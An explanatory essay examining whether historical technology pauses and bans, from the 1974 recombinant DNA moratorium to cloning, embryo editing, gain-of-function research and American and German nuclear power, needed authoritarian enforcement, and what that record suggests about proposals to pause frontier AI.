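# Did past technology pauses require authoritarian enforcement, and what does the record mean for AI?

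## What is the claim, and what would count as authoritarian enforcement?

A pause, or moratorium, on a technology is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no set end. Scientists and governments have halted or banned many things, from above-ground nuclear tests to human cloning, and since 2023 campaigners, researchers and at least one leading AI company have discussed doing the same with the most capable AI systems. Critics argue that nobody could enforce such a halt for long without a police state or a world government.

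The claim has several versions. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, wrote that to keep AI paused for long enough "we would need to create a worldwide police state". Nora Belrose, who took part in the same online debate, warned that the global government behind a ban would greatly raise the risk of "permanent tyranny". AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) quotes both passages and responds with evidence from the history of other technologies. The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, wrote that AI regulation would "in effect require a world government".

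A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by running it on huge quantities of data and adjusting its parameters until its output improves. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and later to run it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. Some laws and proposals set a training compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it, or not do it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Scott Alexander (2023) explains in *Pause For Thought* that models improve both because people find cleverer ways to build them, which is called algorithmic progress, and because faster, cheaper computers let the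 same budget buy more compute. Both kinds of progress also make it cheaper to reproduce the abilities of earlier models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so once a developer releases it, nobody can recall the copies.

### Defection and falling costs

Matthew Barnett argues that if most countries agreed to stop building advanced AI, any one of them could break the agreement and grow rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined, because AI that can replace human labour would in effect multiply its workforce. He compares this to tax havens. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, yet a country that sets a low rate draws capital away from the others, and havens have survived repeated international attempts to close them. The reward for defecting on AI looks far larger, so he expects that some nation would continue unless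 a world government prevented it. Creating that government might mean war with countries that refuse to join.

A reader of the essay objected that the comparison fails if governments come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous to whoever builds it. Dictators want to stay in power and would not hand it to a superintelligence, the reader argued, so AI resembles biological weapons, which also threaten their owner. Matthew Barnett replied that such a consensus may never form, that nations already gamble on fossil fuels while admitting the risk, and that one successful defector is enough. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about the danger. Tax havens may also operate less freely than they once did. Reason (2025) reports a lecture in which the investor Peter Thiel, a critic of international regulation, complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's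 money", and blamed American financial surveillance and the centralised payments network that banks use. One man's complaint is weak evidence, but if he is even half right, states have made tax havens considerably less effective through banking rules and treaties, without a world government.

The second premise, about cost, introduces the need for policing. Matthew Barnett uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the human brain does to infer that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That much compute cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. A reader pointed out that this assumes machines will learn as efficiently as people do. Barnett answered that he had only said "eventually", and that the human genome is too small to store much that would give people a head start. Once somebody has trained such a system, others can copy it cheaply,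 and in time it might run on consumer devices, since the brain draws only 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms.

Governments might instead try to keep chip prices high. He estimates that the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. If a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000 per cent, or elevenfold, about three and a half halvings would bring it back to its original level in some seven to ten years. This assumes that prices keep falling at the old rate during the ban. Another reader doubted that, because large profits from chips fund the price declines, and an elevenfold rise in cost would shrink those profits. AI Impacts makes a similar point about algorithms, expecting progress to slow dramatically once capital and talent have left for other industries.

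Matthew Barnett argues that algorithmic progress is faster than hardware progress and also harder to stop, because it comes largely from small experiments and from ideas that researchers share online. To halt it, governments would have to monitor small groups of people all over the world and suppress what most countries treat as free speech. He therefore concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to keep AI paused for more than a few decades. He calls this conclusion uncertain and does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state.

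### How long is "indefinite"?

Matthew Barnett's argument applies only to indefinite pauses, which he defines as legal restrictions that have no fixed expiry date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defines advanced AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as systems that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual labour. He says he is quite uncertain about the merits of a brief pause. He lists moratoria that ended quickly: a voluntary one in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms; one in 2014 on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them; and a partial one that the US Food and Drug Administration placed on genetic screening in 2013. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 test-ban treaty, and he thinks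 it is unclear whether governments will ever lift their bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit.

He then puts the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10 and 50 per cent and describes three ways it could happen, none of which involves a police state. Governments could legislate it. They could keep extending a temporary halt, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators could tighten ordinary rules until nobody found it worthwhile to build, which is roughly how he reads the history of American nuclear power since 1990.

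His two views are largely compatible because they concern different time spans. He defines an indefinite pause as one lasting at least ten years, but he thinks a police state would become necessary only after a few decades. AI Impacts reports him as saying that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions, meaning rules that tighten and rarely loosen, might hold AI back for 50 years, while a pause of 1,000 years would need something more dramatic. On that reading, ordinary law could sustain a pause for decades, and a police state would become necessary once training was cheap enough for very many people to build advanced AI.

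His premise about defecting states fits less well with his forecast. If any country could leave the agreement and outgrow the rest of the world within a decade, a pause should break in its first years, so his estimate of up to a 50 per cent chance that one lasts more than ten years looks too high. Either the temptation to defect is weaker than he suggests or the bottom of his range is the better guess. When a reader asked how many human clones had ever been born, he conceded that a taboo might halt AI for many decades without a world government to enforce it, though he thought this improbable. Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas a developer needs to train an AI only once and can then copy it. Well-funded companies already want to build AGI, the gains are larger and come sooner than those from cloning, the same chips run video games, and few people are disgusted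 by chatbots.

AI Impacts also disputes the claim about the very long run. An institution lasts 1,000 years only if each generation convinces the next that it deserves to survive, and AI Impacts sees no reason why a police state would do this better than ordinary regulation. By its account, most of the historical evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, so it is a fair basis for judging claims about decades but weak evidence about centuries.

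### Where the surveillance comes from

Matthew Barnett illustrates a global police state with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom likens invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball, not yet drawn, is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. In his scenario, the government closes physics departments, but the secret gets out anyway and people with all sorts of motives destroy cities. In what he describes as the optimistic scenario, the authorities then turn to informants, police raids on private homes and on-the-spot execution for anyone who keeps forbidden materials.

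The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop every individual or small group. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

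He therefore considers preventive policing within states and global governance between them, two capacities that the world lacks. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and when something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

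The capacity needed depends on who can cause the harm. If a lone person can destroy a city, states need extremely effective policing. Bostrom thinks that if a few powerful states have reason to strike first, domestic surveillance does little and might even make conflict worse, and the remedy is governance between states. When many small acts add up, as with greenhouse gases, authorities can usually act after the fact and tolerate a few polluters, but they still need other states to do their part. Some dangers require both capacities, such as a pathogen that an individual could release and that some government declines to police against.

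A note in Bostrom's paper places a race to build superintelligence among the dangers that come from the incentives of powerful actors. By his classification, a contest between a few large AI developers is a problem for agreements between states, and the freedom tag, his surveillance device, has no obvious role in it. The tag becomes relevant if training becomes cheap enough for individuals to do, so Bostrom's discussion of surveillance applies to AI only if Matthew Barnett's premise about falling costs holds.

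Bostrom writes that with policing and global governance in place, the world could safely go on inventing, so he does not offer the tag mainly as a way of halting technology. He thinks giving up technological development in general is hopeless, but that forgoing particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, is sensible. He also lists partial measures that fall far short of mass surveillance: background checks for laboratory staff, licences, and a few closely monitored firms that synthesise DNA for everybody else. He leaves open whether the world should, all things considered, build up surveillance and global governance.

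### Later versions

Belrose thought a truly global pause was unlikely, and that if one did happen, it would give too much power to whoever enforced it (others have responded to this second worry). According to AI Impacts, she and Matthew Barnett both feared that research would move to countries with laxer rules and that better algorithms would make AGI possible on a personal computer.

Hanson also argues that an AI regulator's reach would tend to grow. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so a rule covering all AI above a given level of power would have to cover more firms, countries and kinds of chip every year. No natural line divides AI from other software. Agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology stands still, and he sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up covering most software and hardware.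 Regulators could instead restrict only the most powerful systems of the moment and release the older ones. Hanson answers that if the rule held those systems back, a growing number of developers would catch up with the limit and fall under it. Many nations would have to submit to the regulator in either case, and so far the world has mostly given global regulators powers "to scold or nudge". His "world government" is therefore a body that can compel states in one field, which is a large change from present practice but much less than a single state ruling the planet.

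In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a digital policy research group, replied that every government and every computer firm would have to comply, and that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another or open their hardware and software to inspection. Even if violations could be reliably detected, it argued, nobody could force a large power to comply again. The group adds that a pause that did work would involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The post gives no separate argument for that last claim and doesn't take into account that Anthropic had a temporary pause in mind. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2025), a member of the group, similarly writes that current proposals for AI governance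 in general tend to be infeasible, or to entail "extraordinary centralizations of power", or both.

The objection that a pause is infeasible is different from the objection that it would require tyranny. Matthew Barnett acknowledges the difference but says that either objection should make people think less of campaigning for an indefinite pause. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that states and their citizens would almost certainly rather give up a pause than accept totalitarianism, so campaigning for one hardly makes totalitarianism more likely. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states shaped the last century. That is a good reason to take tyranny seriously in general, but it does not show that governments would choose it for the sake of a pause. A pause that collapses does not leave a police state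 behind, so evidence that states cheat on treaties supports only the objection about feasibility.

### Coercion, authoritarian rule and world government

Popular discussion mixes these ideas together. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes Thiel as saying in 2023 that perhaps people should fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon". Fortune (2026) reports that by 2026 Thiel and a co-author were describing the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who invokes existential risk to justify sweeping authority. The Singju Post's *Apocalypse Now* transcribes an interview in which the interviewer reads Thiel a sentence from Bostrom's paper and presents it as a present-day call for global governance. In the paper, that sentence explains why surveillance inside a country cannot settle conflicts between countries, and Bostrom does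 not judge whether the remedy is worth having.

The claim can mean at least three things: that a halt needs coercion, that it needs authoritarian rule at home, or that it needs a world government. Coercion means making people or states comply by threatening a penalty or force. All law involves some coercion, so the first version is true of any halt with legal force, but not very informative. An AI pause would be coercive in the same sense that building codes are. Only a halt that people kept voluntarily could count against this version.

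Enforcement is authoritarian if it watches a whole population, or if it punishes severely without independent courts or a political way to undo the rule. Matthew Barnett claims that pauses lasting more than a few decades require such enforcement. Evidence against his claim would be a halt that held for decades under ordinary courts and elections, even though someone with the means to break it wanted the technology. That last condition matters because a ban on something nobody wants needs no enforcement.

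A world government would be an authority that can force any state to comply. A treaty that states may decline to join, or may leave, does not create one, even if it provides for inspections. The claim about world government is separate from the claim about rule at home. A dictatorship can eliminate a technology inside its borders with no authority above it, and an international inspectorate with real powers over states might inspect only a few factories and never interfere with ordinary citizens.

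### Five questions for any halt

Whether a particular halt was authoritarian depends on how officials enforced it, and five questions bring out most of what matters.

- Whom do the enforcers watch? They may inspect named sites, supervise an industry or monitor everyone. Bostrom's freedom tag is the extreme case of monitoring everyone.
- What is the penalty? A scientist may lose a grant, a company its licence, a smuggler his liberty. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, people who keep banned materials lose their lives.
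- Do the rules restrict research or speech, or only building, selling and use? Matthew Barnett's argument needs the restriction on research, because he expects small experiments and shared ideas to defeat any pause that leaves them alone.
- Can those affected go to court, or vote the rule out? Bostrom's imaginary ban on physics would do badly here, since the government could not explain the ban in public without giving away the secret.
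- Does anyone use force against other states? Matthew Barnett thinks that a world government might have to fight the countries that stay out. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory impose a scheme on everybody else.

Surveillance of everyone is enough to make enforcement authoritarian. Bostrom's system would qualify even though it blurs intimate body parts and closely oversees its own officers. Severe penalties qualify only if the accused can't get a hearing in an independent court or the law can't be repealed through the political process. A long prison sentence for selling nerve agent is harsh but not authoritarian in this sense if it follows a fair trial under a law that parliament can amend. Limits on research and speech are harder to classify, because a country can impose them with its courts and elections intact, yet they restrict freedoms that rules about factories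 do not. Force against other states bears mainly on the claim about world government. A democracy can bomb a foreign reactor without taking any rights from its own citizens, though the people living near the reactor can't vote on the decision or challenge it in court.

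## Have scientists halted research without being forced to?

In 1974, biologists in a young and very competitive field voluntarily halted some of their experiments for about seven months. Four years earlier, Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into bacteria. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971. Robert Pollack, one of her instructors, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it because he worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff would be safe.

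By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and the gene worked. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy asked Berg, whose committee published an open letter in *Science* in July 1974. It asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Boyer and Cohen both signed, although they had invented the method and had a great deal to gain from using it.

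Nobody had the power to enforce the request. A scientist who ignored it risked little beyond the anger of colleagues. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that the letter caused widespread consternation but that everyone complied. Both helped organise the effort, so they are not neutral witnesses. But Cook-Deegan also found no known violation in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written in 1997 for the federal bioethics commission. No one inspected laboratories, so a quiet breach could have gone unnoticed. A breach was less likely, though, because few laboratories could do the work and scientists gain little from results they can't publish.

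### What the Asilomar meeting decided

The letter had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including sixteen reporters who agreed not to file stories until it ended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records that the participants agreed to resume most of the work behind suitable barriers.

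Berg and colleagues sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, staff worked behind air locks, under negative air pressure, and showered on the way out. Researchers were also to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed on hold, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be greatest at the beginning and to change as people learned more about the risks. They could not force anyone to comply, and until national bodies wrote their own codes, they could only urge scientists to use the statement as a guide.

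The meeting therefore replaced most of the pause with conditions, which made compliance much easier. A researcher who had waited seven months could now do nearly everything he wanted if he had the right equipment.

### Rules tied to grants

On the day the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, applied to the NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies then required the researchers they funded to comply.

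The penalty for breaking the guidelines was the loss of NIH funding, which supported the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, chose guidelines over law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says he did so partly because scientists would accept guidelines more readily and NIH could revise them faster than Congress could revise a statute.

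Accounts differ on whether private companies complied voluntarily. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reported that most of industry had decided to do so, while the National Library of Medicine states that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to comply. No federal statute covered them. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, some of which would have licensed laboratories or stopped the research altogether, but none passed. Still, people in Washington regarded a law as inevitable in early 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks scientists soon understood that a breach could lose them public trust and endanger the whole field. The threat of legislation probably encouraged some of the compliance that a law would have required. Some states and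 towns did pass binding rules, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, temporarily imposed its own moratorium.

A case from 1977 shows how enforcement worked. Early that year Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned two rat genes, one of them for insulin. They used a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but that the director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed his bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In May the laboratory's directors announced the cloning of the insulin gene without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were questioning the group's speed, since a team at Harvard was taking much longer over similar experiments. The breach became public only when a reporter for *Science* revealed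 it on 30 September. Investigators took no further action. A federal judge in a later patent case relied on facts that the investigators had missed, which suggests that NIH was not very good at checking.

NIH could hold up a scientist's grants on suspicion alone. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found through a freedom-of-information request that NIH had no signed agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas at Harvard, who had openly called the dangers imaginary. NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months before clearing him. Then in July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The American rules still applied to him abroad, because they covered molecules made with federal money and researchers at institutions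 that had agreed to follow federal rules on human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the report on his conduct to relevant applications. This was the only deliberate breach that Cook-Deegan found, and nobody went to prison for it.

NIH soon began to loosen the rules. Johnson reports that it made a general revision at the end of 1978, lowered containment in 1980 for many experiments with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and exempted that strain in July 1981. Two scientists proposed that year to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code without punishments. The committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and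 good high schools taught some of them.

So the rules were never tested at full strength for long. Cook-Deegan suspects that more scientists would have broken them if they had been more burdensome or less flexible. He writes that it was one thing to hold position for a while and "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine".

### Human cloning

Withholding grants fails to control research that private money can pay for. From 1980 the US government in effect refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, because the board that had to review such proposals no longer existed. The research moved to private clinics, and Cook-Deegan cites a congressional agency's finding that the federal government had lost its most direct means of influencing it. When scientists announced in February 1997 the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Cook-Deegan warned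 that a funding ban would be useless for stopping every attempt to clone a person, and he thought an egocentric billionaire was the most likely to try.

President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. Congress has never banned reproductive cloning (creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else). The House passed bills to ban it in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. More than a dozen states prohibit reproductive cloning, and the FDA maintains that anyone attempting it would need its permission. Other democracies went further. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, with a sentence of up to ten years, and German law also provides for prison.

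An American doctor who tried to clone a human would therefore risk losing his licence and funding and, in some states, being prosecuted. Comparing the child's DNA with the donor's would prove it, but someone would first have to suspect it, so a family that kept the secret might never be found out. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence. No one has shown that a human clone has been born, and there is no sign that preventing it took unusual surveillance.

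### Heritable genome editing

When Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997, most countries that had considered heritable changes to an embryo's genes did not allow them, but the restrictions varied in severity. Germany treated making such changes as a crime and Britain's licensing authority could not permit it, whereas the NIH committee only declined to consider proposals "at present". The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes far easier after 2012.

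In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A third child from the experiment was born later. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* exposed the experiment after finding its documents on a Chinese register of clinical trials, just before He was due to speak at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not reported them publicly. Norms among colleagues therefore failed both to deter He and to prompt a warning in time.

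In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally, after finding that they had forged ethical review papers. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The trial was closed and Chinese courts are not independent, so the case is evidence that authoritarian institutions have been used to uphold a scientific norm at least once. The penalty was not unusual, since German law allows up to five years in prison for the same act. China added a specific crime for it to its criminal code in 2021.

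Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's annual budget that stops the agency from considering any trial involving embryos with heritable changes. No one can lawfully start such a trial without FDA review, so the clause works as a ban, although it lapses unless Congress renews it. The clause does not forbid privately funded experiments on embryos in a dish.

Companies now want to reopen the field. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing. Cathy Tie, founder of the New York company Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann 2026) described new research in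 which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, which alarmed others in the field. None of this breaks American law so long as nobody starts a pregnancy, but the restraint now has well-funded opponents, which it lacked in 2018.

### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two laboratories doing gain-of-function research, the deliberate enhancement of pathogens, made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers, including the heads of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. The pause lasted about a year, and no researcher is known to have broken it.

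The government started the next pause in October 2014. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers already doing such work to halt it voluntarily, whoever funded it. NIH exempted some projects. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for risky proposals.

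Scientists who defied the pause risked losing their grants, but NIH relied largely on grant applications and progress reports to detect violations. Enforcement also depended heavily on how the paused research was defined. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its planned experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. NIH decided that they did not, on condition that EcoHealth report immediately if a hybrid grew much faster than the original virus. NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to do so, which EcoHealth denied. Whether the work was gain-of-function research remains in dispute. The health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025, most of a decade after the experiments. If the rule was meant to prevent an accident, that was a long delay.

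President Trump imposed a new pause by executive order in May 2025. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had written a new policy, and ended such funding in countries of concern, including China and Iran. Researchers who violate it can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, and officials may hold their employers responsible too. By that summer NIH had told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that the agency was including ordinary work. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal money. Neither pause covered such research, so any state or company that funded the work itself could have continued.

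### Mirror-image bacteria

Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, as gloves do, and all known organisms use the same version. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real.

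No law specific to mirror life enforces the request. A violator would risk their reputation and probably their funding. Nobody has the job of looking for violations, but other scientists would have a fair chance of noticing an open programme, since the work needs large quantities of mirror-image molecules that chemists must make from scratch. No one is known to have defied the request, but the scientists who made it thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could yet have defied it by building one.

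### Were these technologies easy to give up?

A sceptic can reply that scientists gave up things that were worth little or that they could not yet do. Mirror life is the weakest evidence against this, for the reason just given. The work was more feasible in the other cases. Boyer and Cohen's method already worked when biologists paused in 1974, and researchers had made influenza more transmissible before they stopped. He Jiankui's twins show that a small team can produce gene-edited children, though not that it can do so safely. Scientists derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 and cloned monkeys in 2018, so a determined group might well be able to clone a person by now, though many pregnancies would fail.

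The point about money is stronger. In 1975 Berg and colleagues could name no practical application of recombinant DNA, and according to Berg and Singer the flow of products grew steadily only from the mid-1980s, after NIH had relaxed most of the rules. In 1974 scientists mainly gave up a lead over their rivals. The race for the insulin gene showed that this mattered a great deal to them, but no investor was pressing them to continue. Cloning offers parents little that other fertility treatments don't. Embryo editing also has a small medical market, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. Gain-of-function research brings in grants and publications but hardly any sales.

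Larger sums were at stake in two other cases where research was held back without policing the public. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Challenge trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one began only after several vaccines had passed conventional trials, largely because of medical ethics and review boards.

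But those benefits would have gone to the world at large. A company that cooled the planet could not have charged everyone who benefited, and it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from an earlier vaccine. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation, and it expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily. It also finds that scientists have the most influence while a technology is new, before many people have built careers on it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as another plausible case of people resisting temptation but does not investigate it.

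Scientists have repeatedly stopped work they could and wanted to do, even though the worst penalty for continuing was a lost grant, and there were few known breaches. But in none of these fields did the restraint have to hold for decades against companies that expected large profits, so the sceptic is right about that gap in the evidence.

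## How did ordinary law stop nuclear plants, supersonic airliners and ozone-destroying chemicals?

American power companies ordered about forty nuclear reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. After 1978, regulators issued no permit to build a reactor until 2012, and the companies eventually cancelled more than a hundred orders. Congress never banned nuclear power. Sceptics ask for an example of restraint that held against people with money at stake, and this case comes closer than recombinant DNA or cloning because the companies had already spent billions of dollars and expected to sell electricity for decades.

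### American reactors

A company that wanted a reactor needed one licence to build it and another to run it, and opponents could contest both at public hearings. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had to examine a plant's environmental effects even if nobody objected to the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, added many safety requirements, especially after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Some of these applied to plants already half built, so contractors had to redo finished work while the companies kept paying interest on their loans.

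A company could even complete a plant and never use it. The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on a reactor at Shoreham, in New York State. In 1983 the surrounding county concluded that residents could not evacuate in time after an accident, and refused to take part in the emergency planning that the NRC required. The company gave up in 1989 and agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar.

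In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. Power companies sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983. It ruled that states may reject a plant for economic reasons, even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

People still argue about whether regulation or cost stopped the construction of nuclear plants. AI Impacts mainly blames regulation, which it says made American plants ten times as expensive to build. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. From about 1970, rules and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. AI Impacts also thinks regulators had more reason to reject plants than to approve them,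 because the public would blame them for approving a plant that failed but would hardly notice if they turned down a good one.

The timing supports the view that economics did more than regulation to stop new American nuclear plants. Orders collapsed four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so companies no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. High interest rates made the rest harder to pay for. MIT engineers who reconstructed the costs of American plants concluded in 2020 that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Recent projects support the same view. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which opened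 in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice the original estimate under a simpler licensing system, and one at Flamanville in France cost about four times its estimate under a different regulator.

The two explanations overlap, because a rule that delays construction also increases interest costs. Falling demand probably accounts for most of the collapse in 1974 and 1975. Regulation better explains why plants already under construction became so expensive and why few companies wanted to try again. The more cost explains the halt, the less the case shows about the power of law. AI Impacts adds that much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, although it also thinks that replacing coal with nuclear could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

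Enforcement was mild. The NRC inspected power stations and their suppliers, and a company that broke the rules faced a fine or lost its licence. Engineers could still design reactors and publish their ideas. Companies and protesters both used the courts, and politicians could loosen the rules, as President Trump tried to do in May 2025 when he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The United States worked hard to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons but did not try to stop them from building power stations, and France, South Korea and later China built dozens of reactors.

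### Germany's three-month moratorium

From 2002, German law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, during which the seven oldest reactors had to shut down. An eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight restarted. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to withdraw their licences and close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three were allowed to run until April 2023 because Russia had cut off most of its gas supply to Germany.

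The power companies sued. RWE had obeyed the order to close its two reactors at Biblis, and in 2013 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled that the order had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing. By then parliament had passed a law that kept the reactors closed. The case shows that a government can stop an industry for three months on weak legal grounds and use the time to make the halt permanent.

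In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out. But it found that the state owed companies compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce, and for investments they had made in the few months when the longer lifetimes were in force. In 2020 the court ruled that parliament's first attempt to fix this was inadequate. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, received €1.4 billion of this and dropped a separate claim before an international tribunal in Washington.

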